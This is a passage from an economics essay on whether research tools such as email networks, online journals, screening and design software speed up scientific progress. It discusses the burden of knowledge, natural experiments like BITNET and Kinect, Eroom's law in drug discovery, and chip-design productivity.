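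Some critics object that citation habits have changed, so a falling index may reveal little about discovery. The index also misses obvious breakthroughs, such as AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. Other critics blame the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't record later papers as citing those references, and the paper gets the highest possible score. These critics argue that such records became less common over time, which would lower the average even if science had not changed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that the decline remains when they exclude those papers. Even if they are right, the index cannot measure how much papers add to knowledge in total, because it compares them with one another.

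Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen instead asked scientists to compare the importance of Nobel-winning discoveries made between the 1910s and the 1980s. In physics, chemistry and medicine, the scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although science had grown enormously in the meantime. But comparing prizewinning discoveries is a poor way to detect an acceleration, because the number of prizes barely changes from year to year. If scientists made five times as many important discoveries, most of the additional ones would go without a prize. The comparison also stops before the web existed.

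Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures are individually weak but together make a convincing case for a gap between output and progress. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. They doubt that science is simply running out of easy discoveries, because better tools keep opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, with easy discoveries of their own. They suspect that overproduction is part of the problem. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when thousands more appear, attention goes to the already famous ones and unusual ideas get lost. Universities also reward publication counts, which makes it risky to spend years on one difficult question.

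If that is right, AI will widen the gap by making papers easier to produce. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They also expect more errors, because scientists rarely test their software as carefully as professional engineers do, and mistakes in the use of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI. But AI can also find errors, and they think better incentives could change the outcome. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that researchers who use language models have so far published more papers, without a comparable gain in novelty.

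This prediction applies less clearly to research inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that commercial engineers find bugs through tests or from customers, and that companies have strong reasons to fix them. An AI developer can similarly try a proposed training method and see whether the model improves, without needing thousands of other scientists to notice a paper first. Poor benchmarks could still mislead the developer, but crowded journals would matter much less.

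### Which objections would remove the puzzle

Even if they are right, most of these critics don't explain why better tools brought no visible acceleration. Counting progress in absolute steps might show that research productivity never fell, but it would not show that computers made the trend steeper. If Park's index proved worthless, that would remove one sign of decline but would not be evidence of a speed-up.

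The Census studies could even make the puzzle worse. They measure how much research achieves with the tools available at the time. If problems have not become harder, then computers and everything else together added perhaps one or two percent a year to patents per researcher, which is very little for such powerful tools. Alternatively, problems did become harder, as Bloom's account holds, and better tools offset the added difficulty.

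Mismeasured progress is different because it could hide an acceleration, and the precedent argument depends on there having been none. The examples of Wikipedia and Italy show that total factor productivity can miss a great deal, but not that it missed more as research tools improved. Guzey and colleagues don't claim to have found a hidden acceleration. They say nobody knows whether ideas are getting harder to find, because nobody has a good measure of innovation.

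## Careers, teams and the growing burden of knowledge

Innovation is hard to measure, but researchers' careers are well recorded. Patents and papers show how many people worked together, how often they changed fields and, with further research, how old they were when they started. If research is getting harder because there is more to learn, these records should show it.

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. He calls this the burden of knowledge. It arises because everyone is born knowing nothing and learns at a limited speed, and a retiring engineer can't hand over what she knows the way a company can sell a machine. In one of his examples, Ted Hoff had the idea for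 the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

### How the model works

Jones pictures the knowledge behind a technology, such as aircraft, as a circle. An inventor chooses how much of the circle to cover, which is her breadth. Depth is how much she must learn at each point to reach the frontier, and it increases as the economy advances. The cost of her education depends on breadth multiplied by depth.

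People in the model spend a constant share of their lifetime income on education, so as incomes rise, each generation learns more than the last. But if the field's knowledge grows even faster, each person learns a smaller share of it. Suppose the knowledge behind a technology fills ten textbooks, and an engineer learns all ten. A generation later it fills thirty, and engineers study 50% longer and learn fifteen. They know more than their predecessors but cover only half the field, so an idea that draws on the whole field now takes two people. More specialized inventors also have fewer ideas, because they have a smaller share of the field's knowledge to combine.

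The model gives a formula for long-run growth, which we can write as

growth = (1 − σ) × n ÷ (1 − χ + β × s)

Population growth, n, supplies new researchers, and σ measures how much they duplicate each other's work. The parameter χ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they use up the easy ones. The burden of knowledge is β × s. If productivity rises by 1 percent, an inventor's breadth shrinks by s percent, and each percent of breadth lost leaves the inventor with β percent fewer ideas. With n at 1 percent and both σ and χ at zero, growth is 1 percent a year if there is no burden and 0.5 percent if β × s equals 1.

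The starting level of depth doesn't appear in the formula, so a tool that gives a one-time halving of the amount to learn has only a level effect. Inventors become twice as broad, then narrow again at the old rate. To raise growth permanently, tools would have to keep improving as knowledge accumulates.

### The evidence from patents and papers

Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technology categories. To measure specialisation, he checked whether inventors who worked alone and filed two patents within three years switched fields between the first and the second. The probability of switching fell by about 6 percent per decade up to 1993.

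Patents don't list inventors' birth dates, so Jones looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a birthday website and found about 56,000 matches. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The evidence for this trend is the weakest of the three, because the matches cover only 7.5 percent of American inventors and over-represent people who worked independently at some point.

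Jones found that inventors started later and also became more specialized. Longer training could have many causes, but most of them would broaden people's knowledge, so the two trends together are hard to explain unless there is more to learn.

He also compared fields, measuring depth by the number of earlier patents that a patent builds on, directly or through a chain of citations. Deeper fields had larger teams, and their inventors switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, against 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every field. In the model, this happens because people avoid fields that take more learning until the lack of competition there makes up for the extra learning. Incomes and spending on education end up equal across fields, and inventors in deep fields cope by specialising.

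Journal articles show the same shift to teamwork. Jones and two colleagues examined 19.9 million papers and found that the average number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Expensive laboratories can't be the only reason, since mathematics doesn't need them and its share of papers with more than one author still rose from 19 to 57 percent. Cheaper communication might be another reason, in which case some of the growth in teams would be a benefit of better tools.

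Scientists' new work also seems to have less impact the further it moves from their past work, a pattern Hill and colleagues (2025) call the pivot penalty. A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, praised the data but raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). If recognition in a new field comes slowly, for example, early citation counts would exaggerate the penalty.

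In *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, Tabarrok questions whether the burden of knowledge is behind these trends, and suggests that badly designed scientific institutions may be wasting the extra resources they receive. He also argues that knowledge often doesn't accumulate, giving the example of Copernicus, whose sun-centred system astronomy students can learn without first mastering the one it replaced. *It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that science is cumulative almost by definition, because its purpose is to build up good explanations.

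Jones allows that a scientific revolution could simplify a field enough to reduce the burden, but his results suggest that this wasn't happening fast enough in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Institutions probably explain part of the trends, since universities can prolong training for other reasons. But age at first patent and team size rose whether companies, governments or individuals owned the patents, so problems specific to universities are unlikely to explain all of the trends.

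### Four ways a tool can lighten the burden

A tool can help researchers find knowledge faster, learn it faster, use it without learning it, or work with someone who already has it. Earlier tools differed greatly in how much they helped with each.

Citation indexes, search engines and electronic journals helped researchers most with finding knowledge. They cut a day's search in the library to a few seconds of typing. But a chemist who finds the right immunology paper still needs to know some immunology to understand it.

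Past research tools helped least with learning. Textbooks and review articles condense earlier findings, and recorded lectures let a good teacher reach more students, but none of these makes a person absorb difficult material many times faster. Jones thinks better education could in principle keep up with the growth of knowledge, though learning speed "probably faces physiological limits."

Some software removes the need to learn a subject. A statistics package lets a biologist fit a model without knowing how to derive the formulas, and a compiler lets a physicist program a computer without knowing its instruction set. In Jones's picture, this takes a piece out of the circle of knowledge to be learned. It works only for knowledge established well enough to be written into a program, which excludes most work at the frontier. Users also have to recognise when a method doesn't suit the data,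 and the machine-learning errors in hundreds of papers in other sciences show that they often fail to.

The telephone, air travel, email and video calls made it easier to use a colleague's knowledge, but the colleague still had to spend years acquiring it, and the two still had to understand enough of each other's work to cooperate. Even perfect communication would not remove the burden of knowledge. In Jones's model, teams form at no cost, yet inventors still suffer from the burden because a narrow specialist has fewer ideas to bring to the team.

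### Whether the trends changed

In the model, people with a successful tool would train for just as long but use the time to broaden their knowledge. The signs of such a tool would be more movement between fields, a smaller pivot penalty and smaller teams, especially in deep fields such as drugs. Team size is ambiguous on its own, because tools that make knowledge easier to acquire shrink teams, while tools that make collaboration easier enlarge them.

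A large gain in breadth would have been easy to see in team sizes. If team size is roughly the inverse of breadth, as in the model, the rise from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors per team means that the average inventor's share of the field shrank by about a quarter in 24 years. A tool that doubled everyone's breadth would have cut the average team to about 1.2 people, reversing about 55 years of narrowing at that pace. No such drop occurred between 1975 and 1999, while personal computers and statistics packages spread through research.

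Search engines and electronic journals mostly arrived too late for these data. Jones's figures on switching fields stop in 1993, and the counts of inventors and authors stop around 2000. For later years, the evidence mainly shows the direction of the trends. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* describes authors getting older, teams getting larger, and work across several fields becoming rarer and less rewarding. Tabarrok accepts these facts but disputes their cause. Online literature evidently didn't reverse the trends, but it may have slowed them. As with research productivity, we see only the net growth of the burden, after any reduction from the tools.

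Even a clear reversal would not prove that tools caused it. Funding agencies could start to favour interdisciplinary proposals, or journals could become stricter about who counts as an author. A promising new field with little to learn yet could also attract many young scientists and bring down the averages, while older fields stayed as demanding as before. Many of these alternatives cannot be ruled out from a trend across all of science, but they can be by studies that compare universities which got network or online access at different times.

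### Generative AI and smaller teams

*This Time Is Different* (2026) argues that the reversal has begun. It draws on 4.8 million papers from 1950 to 2024 with AI-related terms in the title or abstract. It divides most of those on generative AI into two groups: 16,674 that name a ready-made tool, such as ChatGPT, and 84,367 that name an algorithm, such as the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models.

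Papers naming tools had 3.05 authors on average, while papers naming algorithms had 4.32. Only 19.8 percent of the tool papers had an author from a computer science department, compared with 37.6 percent of the algorithm papers. The tool papers were also spread more evenly across academic fields. They scored 0.451 and the algorithm papers 0.656 on a scale from 0 (a perfectly even spread) to 1 (all papers in a single field). The researchers conclude that generative AI may be reversing the long trend towards larger teams, because scientists can now get expertise from a model instead of a collaborator.

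The comparison can't establish this, because the two kinds of paper involve different work. Adapting a neural network takes more engineering than asking a chatbot questions, so the algorithm papers would probably have more authors even if AI had no effect on collaboration. Tool papers are also more common in the social sciences, where teams tend to be small. Differences between fields can't fully explain the gap, since the median tool paper had no more authors than the median algorithm paper in any field. But the type of project can also differ within a field. In education, for example, an essay on ChatGPT in the classroom needs fewer people than a new system for marking exams.

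Many papers that name ChatGPT in the abstract are about ChatGPT. A geneticist who used it to write code and mentioned this only in the methods section isn't in the tool group, although she is the kind of scientist whose burden of knowledge it might have lightened. A better test would follow the same scientists before and after they started using AI and compare them with similar scientists who didn't. The figures on concentration describe only how papers are spread across fields, so they don't show whether a few well-funded laboratories get most of the benefit.

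### When one system knows many fields

A stronger argument for expecting AI to be different starts from Jones's own assumptions. The burden of knowledge exists because people can't copy what they know into one another's heads. Engineers can copy a trained AI model along with everything it has learned, and a single model can draw on far more fields than any person has time to study. It can find a paper, explain it, apply its method and discuss the result, whereas past tools helped with one or two of these tasks and left researchers to do most of the learning.

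If such systems removed the burden completely, β × s in the growth formula would fall to zero, and growth in the example above would double from 0.5 to 1 percent a year. That would be an enormous change for an economy, but not explosive growth. Growth would still depend on how fast the number of researchers rises and how quickly the easy ideas run out. For a much larger acceleration, AI would also have to do the work of a rapidly growing number of additional researchers or make the remaining ideas easier to find.

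Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, doubt that the need for trained people will disappear so soon. They expect AI to be most useful for searching through huge numbers of combinations, such as candidate molecules, and human judgement to remain indispensable. By judgement they mean the ability to assess the significance of actual and possible situations, which includes understanding context, guessing at causes and drawing analogies. They think it matters most where data are scarce. A model might generate fifty explanations for a strange measurement, but someone has to decide which deserves a year of work, and that may take as much training as before. Agrawal and colleagues also expect the gains to depend on how many scientists become expert in using AI, which gives researchers one more thing to learn.

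They assume that human judgement will still be needed over a horizon of about ten years, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire it. If they are right, researchers will train for about as long as they do now but work across a wider area, because they can leave the details of neighbouring fields to AI. But if scientists develop judgement by doing the routine work themselves, handing that work to AI would save today's experts time while making it harder to train their successors.

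## Natural experiments with networks, online literature and research equipment

Universities got email in different years. Yale and the City University of New York linked their computers through BITNET, an early academic network, in May 1981, while many other universities joined only towards the end of the decade. If the network helped researchers, the productivity of those who got it early should have risen relative to that of researchers still waiting. Trends across all of science can't isolate a tool's effect, because they also reflect everything else that changed at the time, including the difficulty of the problems.

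Economists call such a situation a natural experiment, and they usually analyse it by comparing changes. Suppose researchers at a connected university go from 100 papers a year to 130, while those at an unconnected university go from 100 to 115. Without the network, the first university would probably have reached 115 too, so the method attributes the remaining 15 papers to the network. If research became harder for everyone, that effect cancels out in the comparison. The method assumes that the two universities would otherwise have grown at the same pace, which would be wrong if universities joined because their research was already taking off. It also misses any benefit that reaches both universities, such as when one builds on a discovery made at the other.

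### Who gained from BITNET

BITNET carried email, mailing lists and files, and 365 American universities had joined by 1990. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) report in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* that computing centre directors, rather than scientists, decided when their universities joined. The timing therefore probably had little to do with how well research was going.

*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006), a working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2008, used 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991 to study collaboration between every possible pair of 270 American universities. Once both universities in a pair had joined the BITNET computer network, they became about 40 percent more likely to publish together in a given year. Such collaboration was still rare, with only about 13 pairs in 10,000 publishing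 together in an average year. It didn't rise before both universities had joined, or when only one had, which makes it more likely that BITNET caused the increase.

The largest gain, 133 percent, was between top-tier and middle-tier universities, ranked by their earlier federal research funding. It was strongest for neighbours such as MIT and Northeastern, so email seems to have worked best alongside meetings in person. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers divided the work, with the richer university running specialized equipment and the other analysing the data. Middle-tier universities also published more papers overall in the seven journals, while the top and bottom tiers did not. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that the study could not have detected a rise in total research, because the journals published no more papers as the network spread.

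*The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,771 American life scientists between 1969 and 1993 and found no significant effect of BITNET on the average scientist's output. But access raised the number of papers by 13 percent for women and by about 16 percent for scientists nine to fourteen years past their doctorate. The gain was 17 percent at universities ranked between 26th and 50th and 6 percent at those outside the top 50, while universities in the top 25 had no gain.

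The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (2010), covers 3,114 scientists and does find a positive average effect. The effect became significant after the sample changed, so it is probably not very large. The differences between groups were more robust. A news item from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, UMSL (2011), where two of the economists worked, reports gains of 18 percent for scientists at the lowest-ranked institutions relative to those at the highest, and 12 percent for women relative to men. Anne Winkler, one of the economists, suggested that women had more household responsibilities and so found it harder to travel to conferences, where researchers make contacts. These figures compare groups and don't measure how much total output grew.

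Wernsdorf and colleagues compared university patents by inventors living within 15 miles of a connected university with those around universities not yet connected. Patenting followed the same trend in both groups before the connection, then rose around the connected universities. The increase was about 34 percent of the later average in their main model, and about 11 percent in another model less sensitive to the many universities with hardly any patents. New teams of inventors accounted for most of the increase, and all of it came from patents that cited scientific papers, directly or through another patent.

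Ideas also seem to have travelled through the network, since about 70 percent of the additional citations to earlier patents went to inventors near other BITNET universities. Universities in thinly populated areas account for nearly all of the increase in patents, perhaps because their inventors had fewer potential partners nearby. The increase also came mainly from universities that had already patented more than the median, though that difference is not statistically significant. But the average patent became less influential, receiving about 13 percent fewer citations from later patents.

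In *Are elite universities losing their competitive edge?*, Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced the careers of 3,262 economists and finance researchers who had worked at a top-25 university at some point between 1970 and 2001. By following people who moved, they could separate the effect of the department from the talent of its staff. In the 1970s, an economist who moved to a top-five department produced 60 percent more, measured in journal pages weighted by the journal's influence. By the 1990s that gain had almost disappeared, and having productive colleagues in the same department no longer affected a researcher's output.

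Kim and colleagues think cheaper communication reduced the advantage of working at a top university. Among papers with an author at a top-25 university, the share that also had a co-author outside the top 25 rose from about 32 to 61 percent. But they inferred the cause from the timing over three decades, without using the dates when universities got a network, and phone calls and flights became cheaper in the same period. Nor does a smaller advantage show that anyone became more productive, because the measured benefit of working at Harvard would also shrink if its colleagues and seminars became less useful.

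### Cheaper access to the literature

Online journals made papers much easier to find, but they may also have changed which papers scientists used. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, analysed a database of 34 million articles and found that as journals put more issues online, authors cited more recent work and their citations went to fewer different journals and articles. According to the summary in *Electronic Journals and Changes in Scholarly Article Seeking and Reading Patterns* (2008), Evans's explanation is that scientists who search miss the loosely related articles they would have found by leafing through a printed volume. Links also lead them to whatever their colleagues already cite. As a result, fields might agree faster, but on a narrower range of ideas.

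Critics questioned whether citations show what scientists read. Open Access News (2008) suggested that researchers may look at more articles but cite fewer, perhaps because wider reading helps them pick out the relevant articles. The Wilson Quarterly's *virtually invisible* describes a Cornell study in which articles that were free to read attracted far more readers but no more citations.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) challenged the finding itself in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*. They found that citations had been spreading across a larger share of papers over the long run. This makes it unlikely that online journals narrowed science overall, but it doesn't fully refute Evans, because a long-run trend can't show what would have happened without online access. Other changes might have spread citations out while online searching slightly concentrated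 them.

It is also uncertain whether online literature increased the number of papers scientists published. In *The diffusion of IT in higher education*, Winkler, Levin and Stephan related life scientists' publications to several kinds of access, including access to electronic library resources and the journal archive JSTOR. In a separate study, Ding and colleagues, including Winkler, Levin and Stephan, describe the evidence of a benefit as limited.

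A randomized experiment offers firmer evidence that access affects what scientists write. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2018), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned new encyclopedia articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, then published a randomly chosen half and held back the rest. The wording of later journal papers moved closer to the published articles than to the unpublished ones, and papers cited in the published articles gained citations. Because the selection was random, the popularity of the topics can't explain the difference. But the experiment measured influence, so it doesn't show whether chemists who picked up ideas from Wikipedia did better work or only described the same work differently.

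*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser, 2021) examines an American policy during the Second World War that let publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' permission. The books became cheaper, and citations to them rose compared with citations to similar Swiss books, whose copyrights remained in force. Researchers at less wealthy institutions benefited most, presumably because richer libraries had already bought the expensive editions.

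Access to research materials had a similar effect. Ding and colleagues cite a study of genetically engineered mice that DuPont had restricted until it reached two agreements with the US National Institutes of Health. After the agreements, citations to the original papers on the mice grew faster at institutions that had never worked with the mice than at those that had. Ding and colleagues also cite a study of biological materials that moved into shared collections. Papers using these materials gained citations from new institutions, journals and countries, and the benefit was larger outside the top 50 American research universities.

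### A game accessory that automated motion sensing

Microsoft's Kinect took over part of the research itself, whereas the tools described so far gave researchers access to people, papers or materials. It went on sale in November 2010 as a games console accessory, with a camera and depth sensor that tracked a player's body. Hobbyists soon connected it to ordinary computers. Researchers who wanted a machine to follow human movement had previously needed expensive equipment and specialized knowledge, but now they could use a device sold in ordinary shops. Hardly anyone in the field could have planned for this, so it makes a good natural experiment.

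*Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis, 2020) found that researchers in computer science and electrical engineering produced more ideas after Kinect arrived, and moved to topics that were more varied and further from their earlier work. Researchers who already worked on motion sensing showed these effects, but they were stronger for those who didn't. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that cheap access to the technology changed the kinds of expertise that research teams brought together.

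Kinect therefore let people in one small area use specialized knowledge without first acquiring it and move between fields more easily, which most tools failed to do for science as a whole. The device replaced human work on one task, and the motion-sensing specialists found other questions to study, much as Karpathy describes programmers moving up to higher-level work. But we can't tell from these studies whether a long series of such devices would keep raising output or would mostly move researchers on to whatever remained difficult.

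### Why local gains may not show in the aggregates

Networks, cheap books and Kinect may have helped some researchers at the expense of others, which could explain why research productivity kept falling despite them. Suppose a journal prints 100 papers a year, 50 from connected universities and 50 from unconnected ones. If the network helps the connected universities publish 60, the unconnected ones are left with 40. A comparison would then show connected universities publishing 50 percent more than the others, although the total hasn't changed.

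Agrawal and Goldfarb's publication figures are open to this objection because their seven journals had limited space, and so are the figures for economists. At the *American Economic Review*, submissions per published article rose from 7.2 in the early 1970s to 12.7 in the years up to 2002. With that much competition, economists could have become more productive without each publishing more papers, and Kim and colleagues found that the average number of articles per person fell. The total number of papers in a few leading journals could not show whether researchers had become more productive.

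Patents are different because the patent office doesn't grant a fixed number of them. Wernsdorf and colleagues also did not find that company inventors near connected universities lost patents, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss. Their study is the best evidence that BITNET increased total output as well as redistributing it. If unconnected scientists benefited from reading their connected colleagues' discoveries, comparing the two groups would understate the network's effect.

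Another possibility is that the tools increased output more than progress. The fall in citations per patent is some evidence for this. If BITNET brought 11 percent more patents, the lower estimate, and each received 13 percent fewer citations, total citations would hardly have changed. But Wernsdorf and colleagues found a clear increase when they measured total citations directly in their main model. Among life scientists, women published more papers, but not in more influential journals. Scientists at the top 25 universities published no more papers, but placed them in journals that were about 11 percent more influential. These results suggest that some of the additional output was of lower quality, but not that all of it was worthless. Citations are also a weak measure of progress, for the same reasons that disruption indexes are hard to trust.

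The size of the gains may explain more than either of these. If BITNET had made every researcher in the country 17 percent more productive, the figure for life scientists at universities ranked between 26th and 50th, it would have offset about three years of the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for the American economy. The main estimate for patents, 34 percent of the later average, amounts to about 52 percent more patents than there would otherwise have been. Even a gain that large would offset less than eight years of the decline. The actual effect on the whole economy must have been much smaller, since companies do most American research and BITNET connected universities.

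The gains also went mainly to people who lacked something others already had. Middle-tier universities got access to leading universities' collaborators, and poorer libraries got books that rich ones already owned. These gains end once everybody has access. They also do less for progress if the most important discoveries come disproportionately from the leading universities, whose output grew little. The Kinect and patent results fit this pattern only partly, because experienced motion-sensing researchers and universities that already patented more than most also benefited.

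The evidence suggests that the aggregates stayed flat mainly because the gains from these tools were modest and one-time. Competition for limited journal space distorts some of the results, and lower quality probably offset part of the benefit, but gains this small would not have been visible in the aggregates even without these effects. On this reading, the tools did help even though the trend stayed flat, but the measured gains are far too small to suggest that a sharp acceleration is missing from the statistics.

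This conclusion applies to individual tools and may not hold for computing as a whole, because many modest gains could add up to a large one. Comparing universities that joined a network in 1983 with those that joined in 1987 measures the benefit of joining four years earlier. Both groups already had computers and could read what other scientists had discovered with them. No group of modern scientists has gone without computers for thirty years, so no natural experiment can measure the total difference computers made.

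The results on access are also weak evidence about AI companies, whose researchers already have capable colleagues, powerful computers and the entire published literature. If AI speeds up their work, it will mostly do so by taking over tasks, as Kinect did. Kinect took over a single task, which freed the people who had been doing it to work on something else.

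## Fields where one research task became thousands of times cheaper

Email and cheap books gave researchers modest gains, so it isn't surprising that national statistics don't show them. But in drug discovery, chip design and particle physics, machines made at least one important task thousands of times cheaper or faster. If progress in these fields still didn't accelerate, weak tools can't be the reason.

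### Drug discovery

To find a new drug, a company typically starts with a large collection of molecules and looks for some that act on a protein involved in the disease. It tests the most promising ones in cells and animals before testing the remaining few in people. The early steps have become much cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. Combinatorial chemistry, which builds many molecules at once from common parts, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster than it had been in the 1970s. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure with X-rays fell at least a thousandfold over fifty years. High-throughput screening, in which machines test whole collections of molecules against a protein, became ten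 times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

Yet the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. By 2010 the average new drug cost $2.17 billion in research, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. A hundredfold fall implies that it cost only about $20 million in 1950. Jack Scannell and three co-authors named the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards) in 2012. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell compares the gains in research inputs over the same period to those of computer chips, and notes that DNA sequencing improved even faster.

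Eroom's law describes a steeper decline in research productivity than Bloom and colleagues found for new drugs, partly because it adjusts research spending for prices rather than for graduates' wages, which rose faster.

The 2012 paper, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises, proposed four main causes. The first is that new drugs have to compete with good old medicines that are now cheap. The paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because songwriters would struggle in the same way if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever got bored of them. The second is that regulators respond to each safety scandal with stricter rules, which they rarely relax. Third, companies tended to add research staff and projects because drugs had been so profitable. Fourth, they overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve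 a molecule's chances of working in patients.

Competition from old drugs, stricter rules and overspending would have lowered measured productivity no matter how good the tools were. The only cause that concerns the tools is misplaced faith in molecular biology and screening. Scannell and Bosley point out that drug candidates are more likely to fail in clinical trials than they were in the 1970s, even though better ways of choosing them should have made failure rarer. But stricter rules and better existing drugs also raise the failure rate, so the increase doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

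### Why a better test can beat a faster one

Scannell and Bosley model drug discovery as a search for rare successes using imperfect tests. Each molecule has a score on a laboratory test and a true value, which a company would learn only by developing the molecule fully. The company picks the molecules with the highest scores. Predictive validity is the correlation between the scores and the true values. It equals 1 if the test ranks molecules perfectly and 0 if the scores are unrelated to the truth. Faster screening lets the company choose, for example, the best molecule in 100,000 instead of the best in 10,000, but a higher score is useful only to the extent that it predicts success in patients.

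Suppose that one molecule in a hundred would succeed. Their equations then give the following chances of success for the molecules the company picks:

| Correlation between test and outcome | Best in 10,000 | Best in 100,000 | Best in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 46% | 57% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening a hundred times as many molecules raises the chance of success from 21 to 35 percent. Raising the correlation to 0.5 does as much without any extra screening. With a correlation of 0.1, screening a hundred times as many molecules barely raises the chance of success. Across much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many molecules. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 small, or too small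 to detect, but would be impressed by a tenfold increase in speed.

A faster test can lower a company's chance of success if it predicts less well. Replacing a test that has a correlation of 0.5 with one that is ten times faster but has a correlation of 0.4 cuts that chance from 35 to 28 percent. Scannell and Bosley think the industry often made this trade. Managers can easily count how many molecules a laboratory has screened, but the predictive validity of a new test is "an educated guess at best."

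Using several mediocre tests in a row doesn't solve the problem, because each one rejects some good molecules. In another of their examples, one molecule in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. Finding a good molecule would require screening ten even with a perfect test. It takes 14 with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two tests that have correlations of 0.7, and 70 with three that have correlations of 0.6. The molecules that pass the single test are also more likely to be good.

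This shows that poor tests could cancel out enormous gains in speed, but not why tests would have become less predictive while biology advanced. Scannell and Bosley propose that researchers use up the good tests. A test that predicts well leads to an effective treatment, which leaves less reason to keep working on that disease. Research moves to diseases without good tests, where people keep using bad ones because they have nothing better. In the mid-twentieth century, during the most productive decades of drug discovery, doctors often tried new compounds on patients early. They could test only a few compounds this way, but one patient's response predicts very well how others will respond.

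They prefer this account to the usual complaint that the easy-to-find drugs are gone, because it at least specifies what has run out. The usual complaint is circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research has become less productive.

It is still a hypothesis that tests used to be better at predicting how drugs work in people. Nobody can measure this predictive validity precisely, since that would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people, and there is no historical record of it. There is better evidence that many tests are poor. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, which succeeded for only six. According to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomized trials in people,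 and for stroke there was no sign that animal results carried over. But these figures come from recent decades, so they can't show that tests used to be better.

If Scannell and Bosley are right, faster screening did little because screening speed wasn't the main bottleneck. Benjamin Jones similarly argues that AlphaFold greatly improved one step of drug design but did not speed up the rest much.

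### The partial recovery

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported that productivity had begun to recover after its long decline. Three of its four authors worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies, but Bloom and colleagues' series also turns upward after 2007.

Scannell and Bosley had already noticed a rise in approvals from about 2012. They attribute it to better predictive models for particular cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. In these diseases, doctors can use molecular diagnostics to find patients whose illness matches the laboratory model. Cheap DNA sequencing presumably helped identify the genetic causes. If so, a tool that had seemed to do little for productivity began to help once researchers could use it to make better predictions, decades after its price started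 to fall.

The consultancy Capgemini states that the old trend continued through 2024, but this is hard to reconcile with the number of approvals. The US Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. If drugs per billion dollars had kept halving every nine years, research spending would have had to grow about sevenfold after inflation, and it grew far less. The recovery in drugs per billion dollars has reversed only a small part of the hundredfold fall. It has also been uneven, with only 37 approvals in 2022, the fewest since 2016.

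### Chip design

The first commercial microprocessor, which Federico Faggin turned into a working chip in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Engineers drew its circuits by hand, and technicians cut the patterns into sheets of red plastic film. The factory used these sheets to make the masks for printing the chip.

During the 1980s, software took over most of this drawing. Place-and-route programs decide where each component goes and connect the components with wires. Logic synthesis programs, which spread towards the end of the decade, turn a written description of what a circuit should do into the circuit itself, so engineers could write code instead of arranging individual transistors. Programs could eventually lay out millions of components in hours or days, which would take a person many lifetimes by hand.

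Designers' overall productivity rose much less. The textbook *Embedded System Design* (2002), by Frank Vahid and Tony Givargis, gives round industry figures. In 1981 a designer could complete about 100 transistors a month, so a leading chip with 10,000 transistors took 100 months of work. By 2002 a designer could complete 5,000 a month, but a leading chip had 150 million, so it took 30,000 months of work, or 2,500 people for a year.

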